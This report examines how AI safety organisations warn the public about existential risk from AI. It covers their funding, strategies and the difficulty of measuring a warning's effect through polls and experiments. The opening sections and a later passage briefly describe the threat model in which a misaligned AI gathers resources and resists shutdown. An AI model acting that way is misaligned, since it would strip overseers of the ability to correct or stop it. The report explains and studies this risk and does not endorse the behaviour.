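# How well AI safety organisations can warn the public about existential risk: the evidence

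## The organisations that warn of human extinction from AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are familiar candidates, and since around 2000 a small number of researchers have argued that artificial intelligence should be counted among them. They are mostly concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has built such a system, though several leading companies openly intend to. For two decades the argument circulated mainly among specialists. Since 2023 a handful of non-profit organisations have taken it to newspapers, legislatures and street protests, hoping that voters and governments will restrain the companies. Whether these organisations can persuade anyone is a separate question from whether they are right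 about the danger.

### The argument they want people to hear

AI developers train a modern system on enormous amounts of data until it performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot yet tell from the trained system what it will pursue in unfamiliar situations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest of the organisations, has the slogan that AI is "grown, not crafted". A system with aims that differ from its makers' would have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, since both help with almost any aim. People can correct the mistake if the system is no cleverer than they are, but probably not if it is far cleverer, and they might die out simply because the machine put the planet to some other use. The danger is the same whichever company or country builds the system, so one reckless developer is enough to create it, and a country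 gains little by stopping alone.

The organisations differ in how strongly they state the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques will kill everyone on Earth. The Center for AI Safety called only for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, in a one-sentence 2023 statement that heads of leading AI companies also signed.

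Definitions vary too. ControlAI's campaign page *Superintelligent AI* defines the term as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". A lay reader may find that easier to picture than a comparison of mental skills. But the definition assumes part of the conclusion, since nobody could stop an AI more powerful than every nation.

### Who they are and what they ask for

MIRI was founded in 2000, and its *Transparency and Financials* lists several cryptocurrency investors and the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn among its largest donors. Until about 2022 its staff mostly researched how to build smarter-than-human AI without disaster. They then turned to raising the alarm, a change MIRI (2025) explained in an appeal to donors, and now call for an internationally coordinated halt to the race towards superintelligence. They address policymakers and more or less everyone else.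 When recruiting for 2026, MIRI said it prioritised some groups along with "a healthy dose of 'everybody.'"

MIRI's *Financial Statements* show that it shifted spending from research to outreach in 2025. Outreach spending more than doubled, from $1.76 million in 2024 to $3.80 million, while research spending fell from $3.25 million to $1.76 million. Advertising rose from $250 to $350,309, and total spending from $6.48 million to $7.66 million. MIRI projected spending of about $8 million for 2026, and by March its communications team had grown from 5 people to 13, according to its newsletter.

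ControlAI is much younger. Its leaders, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, write in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) that it was founded in October 2023. At first it ran several campaigns, including one against deepfakes, but since the end of 2024 it has worked only on extinction risk. It wants an international ban on developing superintelligence. Its main audience is lawmakers, whom its staff contact without an introduction and brief one at a time, and it also advertises to the public. Its team had fewer than 15 people in 2025 (ControlAI, 2026). The statement it asks British parliamentarians to sign calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, but not for the ban that ControlAI itself wants.

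PauseAI works through volunteers and protests. It began in 2023, and its Dutch parent foundation dates from February 2024, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*. It wants a pause on the development of advanced general-purpose AI, eventually secured by a binding treaty. It addresses citizens who might join a local group, march or write letters. In its first three years it had about $600,000, which supported groups in more than 15 countries. The British chapter costs around £100,000 a year, according to Miller, and the parent body could fund it only until mid-2026. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders.

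The Future of Life Institute has far more money and a wider remit, which includes nuclear weapons and biotechnology. The physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and others founded it in 2014. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency then worth more than $600 million. It addresses the public, governments and scientists. It asked for a six-month pause in 2023, and in 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

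The Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks co-founded in San Francisco in 2022, does research and advocacy aimed mainly at researchers and policymakers. Its 2023 statement contained no specific policy proposals, but its lobbying arm backed a 2024 California bill that would have placed binding safety duties on the developers of the largest models.

Three other bodies work mainly on public opinion. The AI Policy Institute, which Daniel Colson set up in 2023, polls American voters and presents the results to politicians and journalists as proof of demand for regulation. A sister organisation, the AI Policy Network, lobbies. For *New Polling*, for example, the institute surveyed 2,830 likely voters in ten closely fought House districts in January 2026 and used the results to call for AI legislation. The institute asks for public oversight and binding guardrails, not a ban. The Existential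 Risk Observatory, a small Dutch group that Otto Barten started in 2021, tries to bring extinction risk into public debate through articles and events, and has also argued for a treaty. Barten also sits on PauseAI's board. The Seismic Foundation, a newer body, studies how different audiences see AI and designs communication for them. Its immediate aim is to raise public concern rather than to pass a particular law.

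These different demands reflect a disagreement about how narrow the message should be. Miotti and colleagues hold that a vague dislike of AI is insufficient and sometimes harmful, because governments under pressure will settle for half-measures unless people understand that the issue is extinction. They count staff time spent on job losses or autonomous weapons as a failure. The Future of Life Institute has instead sought allies with other complaints about AI. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Institute for Family Studies, alongside the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI and the Seismic Foundation. ControlAI also signed, so the organisations disagree less in practice than their written positions suggest.

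### Three routes from a warning to a lower risk

A warning lowers the risk only if someone who hears it does something that makes a dangerous system less likely. Voters, officials and people who work in AI could all do this.

The route through voters has the most steps, and people drop out at each one. A person has to hear the warning, believe it, and care enough, despite competing concerns such as prices and health care, to write to a representative or change a vote. The representative then has to act on it. ControlAI had 180,000 email subscribers when Miotti and colleagues wrote their plan, and about 2% of recipients act when it asks them to contact a lawmaker. One appeal to the whole list would therefore produce about 3,600 messages, spread over the United States and Britain. With $50 million a year, the group hopes to have 2 million supporters. At the same rate, each appeal would then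 produce 40,000 messages, which lawmakers' offices in a few chosen states would probably notice.

Going to officials directly takes far fewer people. This approach assumes that most lawmakers have never heard the case in plain terms, and ControlAI's staff report that one honest conversation is often enough to win support. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026) describes a year as ControlAI's only employee in Canada, having briefed more than 135 lawmakers since July 2025 for at least half an hour each.

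PauseAI's organisers object that an official can agree completely and still do nothing, because acting uses up political capital and no constituent is asking for it. For example, at a conference they held at the European Parliament in February 2026, the Belgian member Saskia Bricmont agreed with their position and asked for more public support. If that is typical, briefings work well only where campaigners have already won some public support, and counting sympathetic lawmakers will make a law seem closer than it is.

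People who work in AI could refuse to build certain systems, press their employers for caution, or say in public what they fear in private. Of the eight organisations, the Center for AI Safety comes closest to making them its main audience. Others appeal to them occasionally. For example, several MIRI staff planned to join a march in San Francisco in March 2026 whose organisers wanted the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to promise a pause if every other major developer paused too. Speaking publicly could also help persuade officials. Miotti and colleagues complain that many researchers at AI companies worry about extinction but keep quiet about it. They add that politicians give little weight to an expert who signed one statement years ago, because they expect someone who fears that everyone will die to behave differently.

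### Capacity and effect

An organisation's capacity includes its money, staff, credibility, access to decision-makers, and a message that the public can follow. Its effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without its warning. Most of the figures that these organisations publish measure outputs, such as briefings held or adverts shown, which come between capacity and effect. ControlAI's tally of more than 400 briefed lawmakers shows that its staff can get meetings, but not what those lawmakers would have done without them.

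The price of advertising shows most clearly what these organisations can and cannot afford. Miotti and colleagues take $9 as the average price of a thousand showings on YouTube, with a range from $3 to $23, and assume that people need to see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it. On those assumptions, getting every American adult to remember one message would cost between $17 million and $24 million, which is two to three times MIRI's entire planned spending for 2026. If MIRI had spent all its 2025 advertising money on such adverts, it would have reached about 2% of American adults often enough. ControlAI's paid and unpaid reach in the United States totalled about 200 million showings, or less than one per adult.

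Most of these organisations cannot afford a national advertising campaign. MIRI can afford a book launch, a staff of writers and spokespeople, and advertising in a few places. ControlAI can afford one or two briefers in each of several capitals. PauseAI can afford protests and local groups because volunteers do most of the work. Under an older PauseAI roadmap, €200,000 would add a social media director, a video maker and a web designer, and €600,000 would add directors for campaigns, press and policy. Only at €1.2 million would PauseAI hire a public relations agency for an international campaign. Polls and newspaper articles, the main activities of the AI Policy Institute and the Existential Risk Observatory, need only a small team. The Future of Life Institute is the exception, since the 2021 gift alone would have paid for a national campaign many times over.

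ControlAI's leaders have set out what they would do with a larger budget of $50 million a year. It would pay for about 18 people to brief the US Congress, an operation the size of the British one in every other G7 country, and $16 million of adverts. They put the chance of winning an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI) at about 10% on that budget and about 30% on $500 million. They say these probabilities come mostly from gut feeling. When the plan appeared on a discussion forum as *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, one reader asked whether the group had any record of accurate forecasts, even of its own programme costs. This is a fair question. The staffing and advertising figures rest on known prices, but nobody knows how much it costs to secure a treaty.

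The AI industry has more to spend than these organisations. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, more than twenty times MIRI's projected budget. Not all of that money opposes regulation, since the donors include Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Political action committees (bodies that raise and spend money on elections) that favour AI safety may also be narrowing the gap. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported in October that these committees had become a major source of funds. Leading the Future, a pro-industry committee that started with more than $100 million, had taken in no new donations in the latest quarter.

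Access to ministers is just as uneven. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) counts at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI, in British government disclosures covering the end of 2024 and all of 2025. lgonza belongs to a volunteer community that collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI had about three people on British parliamentary work, and they focused on backbenchers rather than ministers, but the gap still matters because ministers would negotiate a treaty.

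It is easy to get a clear message wrong. When MIRI launched an advertising campaign in November 2026, rcc (2026) objected in *rcc's Shortform* that neither the video nor the website defined superintelligence, and that the video stirred feelings about human extinction without explaining why superintelligence would cause it. Another reader thought it was fine because plenty of people already distrust AI companies. Neither had any data on how viewers reacted.

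This kind of guesswork seems to have been common for some time. The Long Term Future Fund, which pays for work on catastrophic risks, funded a researcher to interview 31 representatives of organisations in the field about how they communicate. Most of the organisations worked mainly on AI, and many had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out with evidence how to do the most good. A minority had a defined audience and a measurable goal. Many said they were trying to reach "reasonably intelligent, reasonably well-educated adults", and many tested their drafts on friends and relatives. Some interviewees felt strongly that quality didn't matter and that the main problem was too little output. The researcher did not measure output or reach, so this remains an opinion from inside the field, though the fact that MIRI spent only $250 on advertising in all of 2024 gives it some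 support.

MIRI and ControlAI have since produced much more. The interviews also revealed a lack of audience research, which extra adverts and briefings do not make up for. Many organisations had wanted to run focus groups beforehand and surveys afterwards, but dropped both for lack of money, time or staff.

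## How the effect of a warning can be measured

A survey after a campaign is useful only if the campaigners decided beforehand what they hoped to change. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a guide for groups that work on existential risk, advises against goals as broad as "inform people about AI risk", because they leave the audience and the intended result undefined. A warning could change at least nine more specific things.

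### From exposure to law

The table lists the outcomes in roughly the order they would have to happen for a public warning to lead to a law.

| Outcome | Usual instrument | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | View counts from advertising platforms; surveys asking who remembers the message | A view may last seconds, and one person can account for many |
| Awareness (naming AI unprompted) | An open question about what could cause human extinction | Answers follow the week's news, and someone has to interpret the vague ones |
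| Belief | A question asking how likely extinction is | Few people have a number in mind, so many guess |
| Concern | A question that names the risk and asks how worried people are | Naming the risk can itself prompt the worry |
| Salience (rank among all issues) | A ranking of issues, or an open question about the country's main problem | So few people put a new issue first that changes are hard to see |
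| Support for a policy | A question asking people to favour or oppose a proposal | Agreeing costs nothing, and the wording matters a lot |
| Action | Counts of signatures, messages to lawmakers, donations and protesters | Many of those who act agreed already |
| Policy attention | Records of speeches, hearings and bills | Officials may talk about an issue instead of acting on it |
| Law | The text of laws and treaties in force | Laws are rare and slow, and have many causes |

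People can skip steps. Someone may support regulation because they dislike data centres, without having heard of superintelligence, and a minister can act on a briefing that voters don't know about.

Exposure is the easiest to measure because advertising platforms count it automatically. Two linked groups that advertise about AI risk, the AI Governance and Safety Institute and the AI Safety and Governance Fund, report that about 5% of the people who see their longer Reddit adverts click on them, compared with a usual rate of 0.2% to 0.6%. They also asked users to rate how much they had changed their minds from 0 to 10, and the average was nearly 5. The click rate is decent evidence that the adverts attract attention, but the ratings are much weaker evidence about belief. The people who gave them had chosen to click and then to respond, and most people are poor judges of how much their own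 views have changed.

Policy questions have a different weakness. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between pairs of opposing statements about AI. The answers show which statements people prefer, but not what they would give up for them or whether they had thought about the issue before the poll.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that the conversations that changed people's opinions most were not the ones that led most people to sign a petition. Its two studies, of 14,779 British adults, tested something close to the common assumption among campaigners that people who become more worried also become more likely to act. AI models talked to participants for about seven minutes about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and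 animal welfare, while a control group discussed a neutral topic. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. In the second study, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Filling the conversation with facts changed opinions most, but it was the least effective of eight strategies at getting people to sign.

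The lack of a correlation is less certain than it seems, because with eight strategies only a correlation above about 0.7 would have been statistically significant, and all eight raised signing by fairly similar amounts, between 16 and 24 points. The more useful finding may be that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already did. An organisation that counts only signatures may therefore be measuring how well it mobilises existing supporters, and one that polls only opinions may miss that mobilisation.

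Polls are the wrong way to measure rare actions. About 300 people came to PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A survey of a thousand British adults would almost certainly include none of them, so someone has to count the crowd at the protest.

### Counterfactual effect and attribution

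When one of these outcomes changes, nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning, so every estimate of the warning's effect (often called the counterfactual effect) needs a substitute for that missing observation. The most common substitute is the situation before the campaign, but it is a poor one because other things that happen in the meantime can also affect the outcome.

*AI message testing August 2026* (2026), for example, reports two rounds of tests by Engagious, a firm that tests political messages. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, the full extent of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, came to light, and Engagious rewrote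 the script around it. The new script was considerably more persuasive, and Engagious thinks this is because it replaced conjecture with a real case. That is plausible, but the script and the news changed together, so the tests can't show whether people were persuaded by a better argument or were already more worried because of the news. An organisation advertising in those weeks could also have credited its adverts with the effect of the incident.

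Attribution means working out how much of a change is due to one organisation or campaign. This is difficult when several organisations contribute, because their shares of the credit may not add up to 100%. For example, a legislator might vote for a bill after a briefing from ControlAI and letters from PauseAI's volunteers. If it took both to persuade her, each organisation can truthfully claim that it won her vote. A donor who totals the successes in several annual reports may therefore count the same law several times. If either would have been enough, each organisation has a counterfactual effect of zero, because she would have voted yes without it, even though together they changed her mind.

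The effect of a real campaign is even harder to measure. *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Teles and Schmitt, 2011) compares two American campaigns that looked similar, one for health care reform and one for a cap-and-trade law (a limit on carbon emissions with tradable permits). Supporters of both worked for a decade or more, spent heavily and sought allies in business. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the floor of the Senate. Teles and Schmitt suggest that the difference may have been mainly luck, in which case copying the winners' tactics would be a mistake. They also point out that one organisation often benefits from another's work. MIRI may be an example. If its two decades of writing supplied the arguments that younger groups now take to parliaments, that effect would appear in the younger groups' tallies and not in MIRI's.

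They advise funders to evaluate advocates over long periods instead of evaluating single campaigns, and to look at how well the advocates adapt and how much others in the field rely on them. They concede that advocates tend to judge competitors too harshly and friends too kindly. In AI safety, judging friends too kindly is probably the bigger problem, because a donor or board member of one organisation is sometimes a founder of another.

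Holley, Carr and King of the Walton Family Foundation, which funds education campaigns, disagreed in the same journal, the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They require each group they fund to state in advance who will change what, by how much and by when, and how anyone will know. They cite as a success a report on teacher evaluation that the US education secretary, Arne Duncan, quoted in a speech, and they call this "clear and objective evidence" of impact. The speech shows that the report reached Duncan, but it is much weaker evidence that he would have acted differently without it, since a politician who already wanted to change how schools evaluate teachers would also have had reason to quote it. The foundation also counted press coverage and downloads. Teles, interviewed years later for Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, called such figures "vanity metrics". He compared advocacy to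 Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, because advocates have to prepare but chance mostly decides when their work has an effect.

Professional evaluators who replied to Teles and Schmitt in the Stanford Social Innovation Review agreed that advocacy is hard to evaluate, but said they can help campaigners spell out their assumptions about how change will happen and then check which ones were wrong. Some parts of advocacy can also be tested in experiments. *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), from the American education campaign group 50CAN, reviews randomised studies of questions such as whether grassroots lobbying works and who gets access to officials. Teles and Schmitt seem to be right about laws, which are few and have many causes. Their pessimism applies less well to the earlier outcomes, because researchers can randomly choose which of thousands of people see an advert.

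### What an ordinary poll can detect

Without an experiment, most organisations have to look for their effect in national polls. Suppose that a book persuades 100,000 American adults to raise their estimate of the risk by 12 percentage points each, which would be a very good result for a book. There are about 260 million adults, so the national average moves by

100,000 × 12 ÷ 260,000,000 ≈ 0.005 points.

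No poll can detect that effect. Even if the book turned all 100,000 readers from unworried to worried, the share of worried adults would rise by only about 0.04 percentage points, and pollsters would need to interview more than 20 million people in each poll to detect the change reliably.

A larger change is still difficult. Say that the share of people who are concerned rises from 43% to 45% between two polls. Pollsters usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power), while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of respondents each poll needs is then

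(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.43 × 0.57 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 9,700.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no answers vary from person to person. The final term is the square of the change, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many people.

A typical poll has about 1,000 respondents. Two such polls would have roughly a 15% chance of detecting the two-point rise. For them to have an 80% chance, the rise would need to be about six points, or some 16 million Americans becoming concerned. These figures assume perfectly random samples, and real polls do somewhat worse.

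Flat polls are therefore poor evidence that warnings have failed. Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, write that there is little strong evidence that the prominent warnings since ChatGPT's launch increased public interest in regulating AI. That probably rules out a very large effect, but the warnings could still have influenced a few million people, which would be a major success for a small organisation. A small rise in the polls is also poor evidence that warnings have worked, because two polls of 1,000 people will differ by three points or more nearly one time in five even if nothing has changed.

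### Designs that could isolate an effect

Researchers can avoid these limits by choosing at random who receives a warning and comparing those people with similar people who don't. Anything else in the news then affects both groups alike.

**Randomly chosen regions.** In 2006 the campaign of Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, let researchers randomly choose when its television adverts would start in 18 of the state's media markets and how many would run. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) report in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* that the experiment covered about $2 million of television and radio advertising. Interviewers polled voters in every market daily. According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, Perry's standing rose by 4.7 points in weeks when the television adverts aired, but the gain was gone a week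 later. Polls taken only before the campaign and just before the primary election would have missed the effect.

Experiments can also compare smaller areas, such as postcodes. The Journalist's Resource describes an experiment by Goldberg and colleagues, who showed online videos about climate change to people in randomly chosen postcodes of two congressional districts in 2019. They surveyed 1,600 people beforehand and a different 1,600 afterwards, half of them in postcodes that had received the videos. Among Republicans, 41% in the video group thought that global warming would harm future generations, against 25% in the comparison group. This difference in belief is much closer to what an AI safety organisation would want to know than a click rate is, though the researchers did not measure how long the effect lasted.

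How long an effect lasts matters because it varies so much. Kalla and Broockman (2021), in *"Outside Lobbying" over the Airwaves*, assigned 31,404 voters to three weeks of television adverts about either immigration or discrimination against transgender people, then surveyed them during the campaign, one day after it or three days after it. The surveys appeared unrelated to the adverts, so that respondents would not just give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Three of the adverts had little influence on opinion, and the effect of the fourth faded within a day. Newspaper opinion pieces had a larger and more lasting effect in Coppock, Ekins and Kirby's *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), where readers moved by about half a point on a seven-point scale and the change lasted at least a month. However, those participants were given the article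 to read, and most people who come across an opinion piece in a newspaper do not read it.

Interviewing the same people twice removes much of the noise, because someone's earlier answer is often the best predictor of their later one, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Design* explains. If the correlation between people's two answers is 0.7, detecting the two-point rise in concern takes about 2,900 people interviewed twice, instead of 9,700 in each of two separate polls. Re-interviewing makes a change easier to detect but doesn't show what caused it. In a study described in its *Paper Summary*, the Existential Risk Observatory questioned people before and after giving all of them a warning about AI. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much of any change came from the warning and how much from participants guessing what the questions were for.

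**Staggered launches.** An organisation that intends to reach everyone eventually can choose the order at random and compare the people it has reached with those still waiting. ControlAI, for example, could pick the first hundred lawmakers to approach at random, then check six months later what share of each group had spoken about extinction risk or signed its statement. The difference would be a direct estimate of the effect of being approached. Lawmakers talk to one another, so some of the effect would spread to the waiting group and the estimate would probably be too low. The design works only while some people are still waiting, so it cannot measure the effect of a book launch or an open letter that reaches the whole country at once.

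A campaign that measures all nine outcomes in the table and affects none of them still has about a 37% chance of at least one apparently significant result, if the measurements are independent. Organisations naturally publish that result. Publicly registering the main outcome before the launch removes the temptation to pick whichever outcome looks significant. The Walton foundation's list of who, what, when and how much would work as a template for the registration.

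Field experiments that use surveys to measure a warning's effect can be expensive, because most people in a chosen area never notice an advert or open the door to a canvasser, and researchers must pay to survey them anyway. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, write that the usual designs are often prohibitively expensive and prone to bias. They recommend combining online surveys, an interview before the campaign, several questions for each outcome, and a placebo. In a canvassing experiment, for example, canvassers also visit the comparison households but talk about an unrelated subject, so researchers can compare only the people who opened the door in each group. They used all four practices successfully in a canvassing experiment of their own.

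Activists with modest budgets have run field experiments. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run with the British climate protest movement Extinction Rebellion, on more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. The researchers varied the pictures in the adverts and whether the text urged people to take part in local climate events or politely invited them, according to LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026). A trial like this is good for finding the better advert, but to measure the overall effect of the advertising, the researchers would also need a group that sees no adverts.

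As of December 2026, no AI safety organisation appears to have published a randomised test of one of its own public campaigns. The closest study is a trial, registered in advance, by Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements. In March 2026 the group randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and offered them a real petition to sign. The trial tested messages on people who had agreed to take part in a study. In its funding appeal on the website Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the group listed the risk that messages which work in a controlled setting would fail to mobilise anyone outside it.

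The Future of Life Institute has had the best opportunity so far to measure the effect of a warning. In February 2026 it launched a campaign for AI regulation that could cost up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, as Hardin (2026) announced in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*. Five states are too few for a good comparison with the other 45, which differ from them in too many ways. But each state contains many postcodes, and the institute could have randomly chosen which of them received the online adverts, at little extra cost beyond the surveys.

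## Experiments on people who read or hear a warning

MIRI cannot easily measure its book's effect on public opinion, but it can ask an audience what they think before and after they hear the book's argument. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, did this with a physicist at Harvard in 2026, and a few other researchers have tested written warnings. These studies measure belief and concern much more directly than a national poll does, but most lack a comparison group to show how much of any change came from the warning.

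### A lecture at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how people's survey answers changed after a public lecture at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke to about 180 people for about 13 minutes, presenting the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Eighty-nine people completed the anonymous online survey both before and after the event.

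The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if nobody interferes with the companies. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and Kestin and Soares took the midpoint of the chosen range as each person's estimate. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range. They also became slightly more confident in their estimates, and the share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

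The paper's abstract gives the median instead of the average. The median rose much more, from 50% to 70%, but the average is a better guide to how far people moved. Because 50 and 70 are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges, the median can jump by 20 points when a few people near the middle of the audience move up by one range.

The size of the change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject.

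| Heard or read before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One further person had heard nothing at all.) This is encouraging for organisations that want to reach the general public, most of whom have heard little. All the groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers did not simply have more room to move. But the top row describes only 15 people, nine of whom raised their estimates. The bottom row is weaker evidence still, since only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models might be easier to align with human values because they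 learn from human writing. That may be right, but with only two changed answers there isn't much to explain.

Respondents also reported their prior familiarity only after the event, so the event itself may have affected which group they were placed in. Someone who found the evening full of new ideas may have realised how little they had known and described themselves as a newcomer, while someone who was unimpressed may have felt they had heard it all before. This would produce some of the pattern in the table even if real familiarity made no difference.

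The audience was more concerned about AI risk than the public. Before Soares spoke, its average estimate was 50.5%. AI researchers answered almost the same question in a 2023 survey, without the assumption that companies proceed unimpeded, and their average was 16.2% and their median 5%. Before the lecture, 93% of the audience agreed that the risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who think the idea is silly do not usually attend lectures about it. This could bias the result in either direction, because people who choose to attend are more willing to listen, but many of them already agree and have less reason to change their views.

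Forty people answered the survey before the event but not after it, and some may have left early because they were bored or unconvinced. If all forty had answered again and given the same estimates as before, the average rise would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

The lack of a control group matters more than any of this. Kestin and Soares calculate that the data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move up than if they were equally likely to move either way. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation, but the calculation doesn't show why people moved up. They had just spent an hour with a speaker who thinks that everyone will probably die, they could guess what the survey was for, and they may have wanted to be polite. Giving the same survey to a second audience after a talk about some other danger from AI would have shown how much of the rise came from Soares's argument.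 Kestin and Soares list social pressure and self-selection among their limitations, but not the missing control group or the fact that nobody surveyed the audience again later.

Soares was also the speaker, co-wrote the book and the paper, and led the organisation that the result reflects well on. There is no sign that this distorted the figures, and the paper prominently reports the unflattering result for experts. But there might well have been no paper if estimates had fallen. The study is best read as evidence that an hour of argument moves a sympathetic audience modestly in the intended direction, and that newcomers in such an audience seldom react against it.

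### Short written warnings

An article costs much less than a lecture and can reach people who would never attend one. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, tested four short texts on 100 Americans in a pilot study. Twenty were friends and relatives. He recruited the other 80 for $125.71 in total through Prolific, a website that supplies paid survey participants. Each person read one text, which took about three minutes on average. The texts covered the opinions of experts, the tendency of AI systems to take their goals too literally, an analogy for superintelligence in which a child has to hire adults to run a company, and a story about humans gradually losing control.

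Of the 25 people who read the analogy, 13 (52%) said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Across all four texts, each with 25 readers, 79% reported at least some increase in concern, and about as many said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

These percentages are much weaker evidence than they seem. Wilson asked people after they read the text how it had changed their concern, but didn't measure their concern beforehand. Someone who has just read an alarming article can easily tell which answer the author hopes for. And since nobody read an unrelated article, we can't tell how many people would have reported more concern after reading almost anything about AI.

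Wilson nevertheless concludes that public opinion on AI risk is highly open to influence, and mistakenly cites a medium effect size (a Cohen's f of 0.228) as support. The statistic measures how much the four groups of readers differed from one another, so it would have been zero if all four texts had frightened readers equally, or if none had affected them. Those differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18), so the pilot can't show that the story about gradual loss of control, which scored highest, is better than the others.

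Hoes and Gilardi designed randomised experiments to test whether warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. These experiments provide better evidence that reading about extinction raises concern, at least briefly.

AI experts seem harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", where AGI meant AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. They then read one of four passages, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. The passages were one by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook; Bill Joy's well-known warning about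 technology in general; Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of rapid progress in the near future; and, for comparison, a *Wired* article that did not mention extinction.

Answers moved slightly towards concern, but not by a statistically significant amount, and people responded to the warnings in much the same way as to the *Wired* article. Field thinks that experts have settled worldviews, in which AI is either a tool that people can control or an agent that they can't, and that a short reading does not change their views. A simpler explanation, that the survey was too small to detect a modest effect, also fits the data. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage. If a person's answers before and after have a correlation of about 0.7, a comparison between two groups of that size would reliably detect only a difference of around three-quarters of a point or more on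 the five-point scale. Field's survey would probably have missed the effect of the newspaper opinion pieces tested by Coppock and colleagues, which shifted readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

Most of Field's experts barely knew the argument: 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence (the idea that almost any aim gives an AI system reason to gather resources and resist shutdown), or knew only the name. And 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. They should therefore have had as much room to change their views as the Harvard newcomers, but their views did not change noticeably. This may be because an hour with a speaker is a much stronger treatment than a few minutes with a passage, and because people who work in machine learning can raise more objections. One of them complained of the "usual dramatic narrativization of events" without evidence, and another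 objected to extrapolating from past progress.

The experts who knew more about AI safety were also more worried, and Field suggests that campaigners should start by teaching the basic concepts. But the correlation is weak (−0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated), and worried people have more reason to read about safety. The reading experiment directly tested whether a short explanation makes experts more concerned, and its results give Field's suggestion little support.

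### How quickly the effect fades

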